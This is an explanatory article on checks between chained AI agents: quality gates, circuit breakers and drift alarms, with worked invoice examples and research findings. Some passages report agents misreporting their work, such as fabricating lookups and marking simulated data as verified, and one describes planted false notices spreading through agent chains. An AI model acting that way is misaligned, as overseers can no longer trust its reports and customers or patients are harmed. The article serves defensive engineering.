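# Quality gates, circuit breakers and distribution-shift alarms between chained AI agents

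## Agents in a chain and the three kinds of check

Quality gates, circuit breakers and distribution-shift alarms are safeguards that engineers place between AI agents working in sequence on the same task. Each agent takes the previous agent's output as its input, so later agents can build on an early mistake. A gate checks a single output, a breaker responds to a recent run of failures, and an alarm compares a large batch of outputs with an older batch.

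An agent is a language model together with its tools and instructions, carrying out one part of a task. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives, and the tools let it do things such as query a database or send an email. Agents form a chain when the output of one is the input of the next. Microsoft's *AI agent design patterns*, a guide for software architects, describes this as sequential orchestration, with the order fixed in advance. Microsoft's *Sequential orchestration*, a training page, gives the example of a law firm that generates contracts with four specialised agents, each working from the complete output of the stage before. A handoff is the point where one agent's output passes to the next. Earlier agents are called upstream and later ones downstream. Many real systems also branch, loop or run agents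 side by side. They all have handoffs too, but what happens at a handoff is easiest to see in a straight chain.

### An invoice chain

Suppose a company uses four agents to bill its customers. The intake agent reads a customer's order and records the items and quantities. The pricing agent prices the order, the invoice agent writes the invoice, and the payment agent charges the customer's account. This makes three handoffs. The company handles 1,000 jobs a day, and each agent makes a new mistake on 5% of them, or 50 jobs a day.

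If mistakes are independent and no later agent repairs them, the share of jobs that come out right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Roughly 185 jobs a day end wrong, although no single agent is wrong on more than 50. About 143 of those are already faulty when they reach the payment agent. The rest go wrong only at payment, after the last handoff, so no check between agents can catch them. The 5% is invented, and a strong model on easy orders would do better, but errors accumulate in the same way at 1%.

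### Why a wrong output raises no error

Ordinary software stops with an error message when it meets a condition that its programmer ruled out, such as a missing file or letters in a field meant for numbers. A language model raises no such error when its answer is wrong. It writes equally fluent text from faulty and sound inputs, and the program that passes the text to the next agent usually checks only its form, if anything. For example, a customer might order 12 boxes of 10 filters, and the intake agent might record 12 filters. The pricing agent then prices 12 filters correctly, the invoice adds up, and the payment agent charges the invoiced amount, but the customer gets only a tenth of the order. This is called a silent failure, because the output is well formed but wrong and no error message appears.

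Silent failures seem to be the most common kind. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems and sorted their failures by type. About 75% were silent. Answers with missing or vague content made up 48% of all failures, and wrong facts made up 28%. Exceptions, the error messages that a program raises when it breaks, accounted for 6%, and timeouts for 2%. Most of the rest were empty answers, which a one-line rule can detect. The exact share of silent failures may not carry over to a current chain, because the figures describe final answers rather than the text at each handoff, and the models were small, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and well behind those of late 2026. The mix also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini tended to state wrong facts, while Gemini-2.5-flash-lite often returned nothing when uncertain, which is much easier to catch.

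A model can also turn obviously broken text into text that looks fine. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant system with some 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, a logging bug wrote an HTTP 400 error page, the standard reply to a malformed web request, into a cache. The language model downstream treated the error text as news and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered to its user as a routine digest. Every test still passed. A crude rule at that handoff, rejecting any text that contains a web server's error code, would have stopped the error text before the model turned it into a plausible article.

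The 22 incidents Wu collected went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. The longest-lasting ones occurred at the boundaries between components, where no test ran. Wu studied one system with one owner and included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the study shows how long silent failures can last in a system with many tests, but not how common they are.

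Software written by agents has a similar problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks. In each failure, the code passed its unit tests but fell short on security. The study also traces how an omission at one stage carried through to the next.

### What each safeguard compares

A quality gate checks a single output at a handoff and accepts it, rejects it or flags it for attention. Some gates apply a contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what the handoff must contain and which values are allowed. Others use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's work. Both kinds of gate assess each output separately, so they need no memory of earlier ones.

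A circuit breaker does need that memory, because it counts recent failures at a handoff. When the count passes a limit, say 10 of the last 20 outputs, the breaker trips and stops work flowing through the handoff. It later lets a little work through to test whether to resume. (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses the same name for an unrelated training method, which makes a model less likely to produce harmful text by changing its internal representations.) Engineers took the device from ordinary networked software, where the failures are calls to a remote service that return an error. Few failures in an agent chain raise an error, so a breaker there usually needs a gate to identify them, and it misses any failure the gate misses.

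A distribution-shift alarm is a statistical test on many outputs together. It compares recent outputs with a baseline sample that the operator collected while the system was known to work, and fires when the two no longer look alike. It can fire even when no individual output is wrong, and it does not identify which outputs caused it to fire.

Some faults are easy to match to a check. If the pricing agent misplaces the decimal point and turns $48.70 into $4,870, a gate with a sensible price range rejects the output, while one bad price in a thousand barely changes the breaker's count or the alarm's statistics. If the price list goes offline and every price comes out as zero, the gate rejects them all, but the intake and pricing agents keep running and costing money until a breaker stops them.

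In a harder case, the pricing agent starts dropping the cents from every price after a model update, so that $48.70 becomes $48.00. The gate's contract allows any price within 5% of the list price, to leave room for discounts. The gate therefore accepts $48.00, which is only 1.4% low, and nearly all the other rounded prices. The breaker doesn't trip because it has no failures to count. If the cents were evenly spread from 0 to 99 before the update, the company now loses an average of 49.5 cents per job, or about $495 a day.

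Taken together, the prices look very odd, because all of them are whole numbers of dollars, compared with about one in 100 in the baseline sample. Five in a row would turn up by chance once in ten billion tries, so an alarm that tracks the cents could fire within a handful of jobs. An alarm on the average price would be nearly useless here. With prices spread evenly between $20 and $2,000, it would take about 1.3 million jobs, more than three years of work, for the chance variation in the average to shrink to the size of the 49.5-cent loss. So the operator has to choose the right thing to measure before knowing what will go wrong.

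A gate that recalculated each price to the cent would have caught the first rounded one. The case is hard only because the gate tolerates some error. Most gates on an agent's work must do so, because a company that could compute the exact answer by rule would have little need for the agent.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. A faulty output that the check doesn't flag is a miss.

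At the first handoff of the invoice chain, 50 of the day's 1,000 outputs are faulty and 950 are sound. Suppose a gate there has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the faulty outputs and misses 10, and it also flags 95 sound ones. Most of the day's 135 flags are therefore false alarms, even though the gate is right about 895 of the 1,000 outputs. Neither rate means much without the other, since a gate that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

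Breakers and alarms also raise false alarms, but their errors are events in time. An alarm's false alarm rate is usually measured by the average run length, the mean number of observations before it fires when nothing has changed.

### Who recommends these checks

One prominent recommendation comes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) published in December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, and the experts who evaluated it included people from NIST (the US standards institute), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), summarises entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", as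 false signals that cascade through automated pipelines.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, gives an example from network defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because somebody planted a false alert. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and run their automated playbooks, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network. The organisation suffers an outage, though the traffic was harmless. The remedies Sotiropoulos lists include watching agents for drift, throttling them, and not letting their actions "propagate unchecked across workflows".

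The entry's own guidelines come even closer to the three safeguards. The developer Velida quotes them in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*. They call for checkpoints before outputs pass downstream, "circuit breakers between planner and executor", and tracking an agent's decisions against baselines. Velida then applies each guideline to a health-tracking assistant built as a side project. The assistant has a circuit breaker, which came with a standard library and detects failed network calls. It has no automated check on what the agent writes and no comparison with a baseline. This is only one project, but the pattern makes sense because the missing checks, unlike the breaker, require someone to decide what good output looks like.

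OWASP's list is a security document based on expert judgement and reported incidents. It is a good reason to take the safeguards seriously, but it doesn't establish whether they are worth using in a given chain. In the invoice chain, a gate at every handoff adds 3,000 checks a day.

### The argument for checking between agents

The case for paying that cost comes down to four premises:

1. Errors pass down the chain, and later agents build on them instead of repairing them.
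2. An error is easier to catch soon after it arises than at the end of the chain.
3. A check can separate faulty work from sound work at a tolerable rate of false alarms.
4. Stopping or repairing the work at that point leaves the run better off than letting it continue.

The argument depends on all of them. If downstream agents repaired most of what reached them, for instance, a gate would mainly duplicate work the chain already does.

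*AgentAsk* (2025) asserts that errors persist along the chain and should be caught early. It compares a distorted intermediate result to a subtle formula error in a spreadsheet, which corrupts every chart drawn from it, and claims that asking to verify the value at the handoff contains the damage. *Dittany* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent receives a plausible but unsupported result and builds a well-formed continuation on that unverified premise. Both accounts are plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often errors spread this way. Some errors are also easier to see later. If a customer who means to order 12 filters orders 120, the order looks normal at intake and stands out only when compared with that customer's past invoices.

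Wu reports an audit of 15 incidents in which the system's governance checks, which numbered 827 by the end of the study, had prevented none of the incidents in advance but blocked 87% from recurring once the operators had learned what to look for. The zero is partly a selection effect, because a failure that the checks had prevented would not have become an incident to audit. Even so, a check catches the errors its author anticipated, so new kinds of error can get past it.

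The last premise can fail even when nothing is wrong with the work. A failed run may hold many sound results beside the faulty ones, as *Dittany* points out, so a stop that discards everything loses those too. The check may also be mistaken. Ma and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly in a design where one agent carries out a plan and another reviews the result and revises the plan. The first agent found and returned the correct answer, but the reviewer kept rejecting it until the run timed out.

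## How an error travels from agent to agent

The invoice chain's success rate of about 81% follows from a general formula. If each agent gets its own part right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never repaired, a chain of n agents gets the whole job right with probability pⁿ. With p still at 95%, ten agents would succeed on about 60% of jobs and twenty on 36%. For a four-agent chain to get 95% of jobs right, each agent would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

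Real chains can do better or worse than this. If the same 50 awkward orders cause mistakes in all four agents, only 50 jobs a day go wrong instead of 185, because the later mistakes affect jobs that have already gone wrong. Repairing mistakes along the chain also reduces the number of failed jobs. But a company that tests each agent alone may overestimate p, because an agent can behave differently when it works with others.

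To add repair to the model, let e be the chance that an agent produces a faulty output from a sound input, and r the chance that it produces a sound output from a faulty one. If a share s of jobs is sound before an agent, the share after it is (1 − e)s + r(1 − s). With e at 5%, the four-agent chain succeeds on 81.5% of jobs when r is zero, 88.3% when r is 30% and 91.3% when r is 50%. If r were 100%, the chain would fail about as often as its last agent does alone. Assuming that errors pass down the chain therefore means assuming that r is low.

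Sometimes r has to be low because the downstream agent lacks the information it needs. If the pricing agent sees only an order for 12 filters, it can't know that the customer wanted 12 boxes of 10.

### When the downstream agent has the evidence

An agent that can see the original evidence has a better chance of noticing a mistake, but it often follows the upstream agent anyway. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, had one agent draft an answer and a second agent give the final answer after reading the draft and the source material. They also ran the second agent without the draft, and it answered correctly in 2,667 cases across five question sets and five models in the second role. With the draft in view, it got 297 of these cases (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. The first agent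 was right on about 60% of the questions, so the rate after a wrong draft must have been higher than 11.1%.

In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers audited, the second agent copied the wrong answer from the draft into its final answer.

One of the sets asked for database queries, and the first agent got 92 of them wrong. GPT-4o-mini, as the second agent, would have got 17 of these right on its own, but it got only 6 right after reading the first agent's draft. In the model above, the draft cut r from about 18% to 7%.

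In the reasoning the researchers examined, the second agent typically cited the relevant passage and then adopted the wrong answer, so it hadn't simply overlooked the evidence. Labelling the draft as unverified made no clear difference, and neither did telling the agent to put the evidence first. Having the agent answer before it saw the draft didn't solve the problem either.

Drafts also corrected answers that the second agent would have got wrong. When the second agent had the evidence, the help and harm nearly cancelled out, with an average effect of −0.6 percentage points. Withholding upstream output would not solve the problem, because removing the first agent's correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. The experiment covers only two agents, short answers and perfect source material. In most chains, the downstream agent does a different job from the upstream one, so it probably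 has fewer chances to notice a mistake than an agent answering the same question.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can follow an error through a longer chain by planting it themselves. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular multi-agent frameworks by putting an outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, a four-agent chain built with LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Reviewer agents didn't reliably stop the spread. However, developers train agents to follow their instructions, so these rates partly measure how well agents do that.

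The wording of a false claim in an ordinary message strongly affected whether it survived. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim, it reached the LangChain chain's final result in at most 3.3% of runs. When they added phrases such as "per company policy", it did so in 85% to 97%. MetaGPT, which also runs its agents in order, let through more of the bare claims, up to 47% on one type of task. So agents can reject a false claim, but they often don't if it looks like normal business. An upstream agent's mistake also looks like normal business, but nobody has worded it to persuade, so it probably survives more often than a bare false claim and less often than one with the added phrases.

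The same researchers fitted a model of how a false claim spreads. In the model of a straight chain, an agent's probability of holding the claim changes each round from s to (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)βu, where u is the probability that the agent just upstream holds it, β is the chance that the claim crosses the handoff, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. The best fit for the attacks on the LangChain chain was β = 0.985 and δ = 0.002, so nearly every agent picked up the claim and almost none dropped it.

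A late correction also has more output to undo. One round of output had been built on the error when it was corrected at the second step, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth. Errors may also become harder to detect, according to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026).

Agents repaired errors much more often in other experiments. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent system that answered questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error in one agent's input lowered final accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points, while an error in material shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

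The gap makes sense, because agents with a clean copy of the facts can outvote or correct one that was misled, but if they all have the same bad copy, they agree on the error. Only one of the six systems was a plain sequence, and several of the others let agents vote or debate, so a chain probably has less protection than the 2 to 4 points suggest. In the invoice chain, one agent's wrong quantity becomes a shared error at the first handoff if the later agents see only the intake record and not the customer's order.

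Counts of how far an error has spread can also be too high. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The judge model counted other agents' reports of the mistake as new mistakes. Xie and colleagues avoided this by leaving out any agent that explicitly rejected the planted claim.

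### Errors that arose naturally

Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the first fault that led to it. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions based on adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that the agent had never done. In 10 runs, the fault occurred at the handoff, when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the team never saw the real question.

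In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure. No agent acted on it in 60 of those 68 (88%). Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), but no response removed the wrong belief or plan that the agents were working from. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same belief, and the problem came back in another form. Stopping a chain and restarting it is often not enough. Restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

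These figures don't give a value for r, because the study covers only failed runs. When agents notice and repair a mistake, the run usually succeeds and never enters the sample, so it is not very surprising that no response removed the faulty state. The finding about contrary evidence is more useful for the argument, because it means that a check would often have had evidence to use.

A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the researchers have no figures on how well it agrees with human annotators. But they compared its labels with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59% of those, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of where people had marked the decisive step, although the two labels mean slightly different things. Some of the failures also had an outside cause. In just over half of the 29 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content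 filter cut the run short, and the surrounding program issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Agents that check less in a team

Working in a team can also make agents less careful about the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

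With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team on another.

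On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they had discovered this. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, and the researchers note that this kind of analysis can't establish cause.

They also tried something close to a quality gate, in which a reviewer had to approve each coder's work. It didn't reliably close the gap, even when they told the reviewers to consider the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole program and put one coder in charge of meeting it, with permission to change any part of the code.

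All the models were Claude models, and the coders worked side by side rather than in a chain. Because the two goals conflicted, part of the gap may reflect a different choice between safety and cost rather than a mistake. Still, the same thing could happen in a chain, where every agent can do its part correctly while nobody checks whether the customer gets what they ordered.

### Using fewer agents

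Reducing the number of handoffs can limit the spread of errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave each arrangement the same computing budget. By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the agents' work.

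These numbers are weak evidence for checking in a chain, because none of the five arrangements was a straight chain. The "independent" agents worked in parallel, and a final step merged their results without comparing them. The measure also estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text in the logs, rather than counting wrong results. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for a single agent. Teams with a coordinator failed on 53.7%, so the coordinator roughly made up for the harm from splitting the work. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the systems, their measure of error growth didn't significantly predict performance.

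The results on sequential planning are more relevant to a chain. The task was to craft items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the teams' success rates ranged from 34.6% down to 17.0%. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A coordinated team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was needed, and used much of its token budget on messages. That budget averaged 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so teams with larger budgets might come closer to the single agent's success rate.

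Teams did far better on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time. A central coordinator raised the success rate there from 34.9% to 63.1%.

An invoice job is more like the Minecraft tasks, since the invoice agent can't start before the pricing agent has finished. Merging the two would remove a handoff. If neither repairs the other's mistakes, together they get 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of jobs right, so merging them would help if the merged agent beat that figure. The company might still keep at least one handoff, to a separate payment agent, so that no agent that reads customers' messages can also charge their accounts.

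## Quality gates made of fixed rules

The simplest quality gate is ordinary code that tests an output against fixed rules. It takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same output. A form rule tests whether the required fields are present and have the right type, such as a number for a price. A contract rule tests whether an agreed source, such as a price list or a customer's signed terms, allows the values in those fields. A consistency rule compares one handoff with others, for example to test whether the customer is still the same and the totals add up.

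### Form rules

A form rule needs an output divided into named fields. Agents usually write this output in JSON, a common text format for data. A schema lists which fields must appear and each field's type. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes handoffs built on an agreed schema, which lets the receiving side check that an output is complete.

Format errors are common enough to make fixed-rule checks worthwhile. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 agent software projects and found that mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, at 28.0%. The sample comes from bug reports and fixes, so it probably overstates the share of faults that are easy to notice.

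Many model providers can now force an output to fit a schema. This leaves a form gate little to catch, but the output can still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, each with a known right answer. With the schema enforced, every output was valid, but the best model got only 81.3% of the orders exactly right and the weakest got 2.0%. The best model did about as well when it was only instructed to follow the schema (83.0%). One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and a model recorded both with avocado. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the error rates don't carry over to a current chain, but a schema can't detect this kind of error whichever model makes it.

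Newer models show a similar gap. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4, the top scorer overall, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got every field right only 46.9% of the time. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong if the answer key has "American". The researchers' company had its own model in the comparison, though it didn't come first.

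Forcing output into the right form can hide an error. In one experiment in *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), the small model Gemma 4 12B wrote records grouped by tenant (a customer of a shared system). Without restrictions, it closed part of the structure too early in 14 of 24 outputs. A grammar that allowed only the right structure removed those errors, but the model then left out one tenant's 24 records in 13 of the 24 outputs. These outputs were valid, so a gate that checks only form would have accepted them. Adding the required number of tenants to the grammar made all 24 outputs correct. A gate could use the same number to reject outputs with too few tenants.

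*The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports the same shift from invalid outputs to valid but wrong ones in other small models. It also notes that retrying can repair broken JSON but doesn't fix a wrong answer in valid JSON. A chain that retries only after a formatting error will therefore pass on a wrong answer in valid JSON without retrying.

### Contract rules

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) demonstrates a contract rule on a chain of intake, pricing and invoice agents. The customer's contract allows a discount of up to 10%, but the pricing agent applies 40%. Suppose the list price is $1,000, so the pricing agent outputs that price, the 40% discount and a total of $600. Every field is present and numeric, and the total matches the price and discount, so without a contract rule the invoice agent bills $600. With the rule, the gate compares the discount with the 10% limit and rejects the output before it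 reaches the invoice agent. The lowest total the contract allows is $900, so the rule saves the company at least $300.

Comparing two percentages takes one line of code. Supplying the 10% is harder, because somebody has to turn each customer's terms into values that the gate can look up, and keep them current. This went wrong even in Elina's own tests, where the gate in a sales workflow used one customer's contract for all five simulated customers, so the rules based on it were meaningful for only one of them.

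A contract can also state what an agent needs before it can comply. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service supplies no limit, the agent hasn't broken its side of the contract, but the gate has nothing to compare the refund with. The cautious choice is to hold the refund until the limit is available.

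Some quality gates approve by default. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The program asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy, and allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Five of the six paths through the code end in approval. STORM, a research-writing system, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" approves the topic.

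The same study examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. Given a description of each call's purpose but not the code, a model listed the conditions the call had to meet. The researchers compared this list with what the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the results. The code ran some check both before and after the call in 82% of places, but it enforced every listed condition in only 5.3%. The median place enforced a third of its listed conditions.

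Most of the code that ran after a call extracted the usable part of the reply or handled errors. Weng and colleagues counted 557 rules for extracting and tidying replies, but only 114 that tested a value against a list or range. They also found 268 rules about a reply's form that code could have tested but that appeared only as requests in the prompt. For example, a trading system asked the model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code tested only whether the reply called a tool.

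The 5.3% is a harsh measure because a single weak rule is enough for a place to fail. Other analysts might have listed somewhat different conditions, and many of the missing rules would make little difference in practice. Still, the presence of a check is clearly weak evidence that a handoff is safe.

A contract rule also depends on what the agent writes down. In Li's restaurant tests, a customer who wanted no dairy asked for cheese sauce on fries, and one model accepted the order. A gate with the menu's list of allergens could reject it, but only if the agent had recorded the dairy restriction. Otherwise it would pass as an ordinary order for fries with cheese sauce. The two bowls with avocado would pass too, because the menu allows both the quantity and the topping.

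### Consistency rules

Suppose the invoice agent puts the wrong customer's number on an invoice, and that customer has the same discount terms as the right one. A contract rule accepts the invoice because every value is allowed, but a rule that the customer number must match the intake record rejects it. In one of Elina's tests, a product had prices of €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three marketplaces, and a rule that compared them caught the difference before the prices went any further.

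Limits that several agents share also need this kind of rule. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a company whose service agents can each credit a customer up to an individual limit, while the customer's combined credits are capped below the sum of those limits. If each agent can give $50 and the cap is $100, three $40 credits each pass a contract rule but together exceed the cap by $20. The gate still checks one credit at a time, but it has to keep a running total of each customer's credits to enforce the cap.

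Checking that values stay consistent between handoffs won't catch an error in the first value. If the intake agent records 12 boxes as 12 filters, every later handoff can match the intake record and still be wrong.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how much harm a wrong first record can do. They gave eight models 200 workflows in which several steps usually concerned the same person, account or document. In 18% of the workflows that started with the right record, the agents later switched to a wrong one. A lock that made every step reuse the first record prevented these switches. But when the researchers planted a wrong record at the start, the agents took 2,746 wrong actions with the lock and 907 without it, because without the lock they often went back to the right record.

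Since the researchers planted the error every time, these numbers measure how much damage the lock does when the first value is wrong, but not how often that happens. A gate that only compares records would be less harmful than a lock because it doesn't replace a right value with a wrong one. But it also couldn't tell which value is right, so it would flag the agent that corrected the mistake instead of the one that made it.

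Comparing each output with the customer's original order avoids this problem. That is easy if the order came through a web form with separate boxes for the quantity and the unit. If it came as an email, a fixed rule can't reliably extract the quantity. Suresh Babu and Indukuri had a second model reread the original request. This cut the wrong actions to 189, but needless requests for clarification rose from 743 to 2,056.

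A handoff should also include a separate field for whether anyone has verified a claim, because summaries tend to drop that information, as Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement*.

### The Maat trials

Elina also tested whether rules at handoffs improve the outcome of a whole run, using Maat, a gate that applies all three levels of rule without a language model. Elina works at SynWe, which sells Maat and keeps the core of the system private, so outsiders can inspect the published results but can't fully reproduce them.

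The trials used six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina planted faults in data that the agents would trust, such as a discount or a patient's identity. Each workflow ran in three modes: with the gate off, with the gate recording problems but letting work continue, and with the gate stopping the run when it found a problem. There were 522 trials, 174 in each mode. A program scored every run from 0 to 7 on seven fixed checks.

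In one insurance run, an agent approved a payout of €1,310 when the contract provided for €810, and the gate stopped the run before payment. The gate also caught a claimant's number that changed between agents, and medical data marked for processing outside the EU, which the workflow's rules prohibited.

The table shows the corrected results for runs that the gate could stop, compared with runs without the gate. The "selected runs" are those that either finished or stopped for a verified fault. The last column adds the other runs and counts their stops as failed work.

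| Workflow | Agents | Runs with the gate | Stops | False alarms | Score change, selected runs | Score change, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 6 | 25 | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 10 | 25 | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 12 | 25 | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process discovery | 12 | 30 | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 15 | 45 | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
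| Health insurance | 10 | 24 | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

On the selected runs, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows but stayed flat in software development. The software development agents kept returning to the original specification, so they had other chances to notice a fault. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that an error does less damage when other agents have a clean copy of the facts.

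These gains make the gate look better than it is, because the selection leaves out 39 runs that the gate stopped without a verified fault. Only 9 of the 25 hospital triage runs remain. A run stopped for a verified fault also receives the full score, although it never produces an invoice or a decision about the patient. The score can therefore rise because the gate prevented more bad work, even if the amount of good work stayed the same.

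Elina then read all 94 stops. In 45, the gate had stopped the planted fault, and in 13 it had stopped another real fault, such as a total that didn't match the items on the bill. One was a proper escalation because the agent couldn't determine a payout. The remaining 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work. These don't exactly match the 39 excluded runs because Elina judged the false alarms herself, while a scoring rule decided which runs to exclude.

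If stops without a verified fault count as failed work, the system with the gate scores lower than the one without it in four of the six workflows. It scores higher in process discovery and e-commerce, where the gate raised only one false alarm in 75 runs. The trials therefore give some support for checking between agents, but only where the rules rarely stop sound work. A false alarm might do a company less harm than this scoring implies if a person can quickly release the stopped job. The runs were few and simulated, and a different model might make different mistakes or fix more of the planted ones.

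### How false alarms looked like successes

The first version of Elina's paper reported gains of 2.9% to 26.5% in all six workflows. According to that version, a stop earned credit only if the gate had found the planted fault. But for business sales, hospital triage and software development, the scoring programs gave full marks to any stop before the final output. For insurance and e-commerce, they accepted any finding serious enough to stop the run.

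Hospital triage therefore showed a gain of 12.4%, although 17 of the gate's 22 stops there had interrupted correct work. The false alarms also made the gate look cheaper, because a stopped run makes no further model calls. The reported cost saving in hospital triage was 49%, but it was 21% on the selected runs. Elina found the scoring error after publication, rescored the saved runs and withdrew the claim that the gate had improved every workflow.

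The false alarms came from faults in the gate and its settings:

- In 22 cases, a circuit breaker's memory of earlier trials had made the gate too strict, and it then overlooked sources that the agents had supplied.
- In 8 cases, an answer was empty but correct, such as a list of allergies for a patient who had declared none.
- In 4 cases, an agent had correctly denied an insurance claim, but the gate compared the payout of €0 with the amount for a claim that the insurer should pay.
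- In 1 case, the gate mistook the number of transactions in each country for a tax rate.

Some of these faults are easy to prevent once somebody has seen them. For example, if the contract requires the agent to write "none declared" when a patient reports no allergies, a blank field means the agent skipped the question. The denied claims need a rule that first checks whether the policy covers the claim and then chooses the amount to compare. Elina has since fixed the faults and tested the fixes on the saved outputs, but has not yet reported a new live run.

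A fixed rule repeats its mistake on every input of the same kind. In *NeuroPilot* (2026), a rule for sorting brain scans excluded every series labelled "DERIVED" and so discarded an entire valid cohort. The rule was a comparison for the paper's AI agent, which handled the same scans correctly, so this isn't evidence about gates between agents. But a gate with such a rule would block every job of that type until somebody corrected the rule. The one advantage is that a repeated mistake is easier to find and reproduce than an occasional one.

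### Testing the rules before they can stop work

A gate that raises no alarm is also easy to misread. Elina lists several possible explanations besides a sound output. The test may never have produced the fault that the rule checks for, an earlier rule may have stopped the run first, or the agent may have repaired the planted fault before the handoff. The rule may also be reading the wrong field, or comparing the right field with the wrong value. The audit found that the rules meant to catch a changed patient number and an inflated usage figure had missed them in the original runs.

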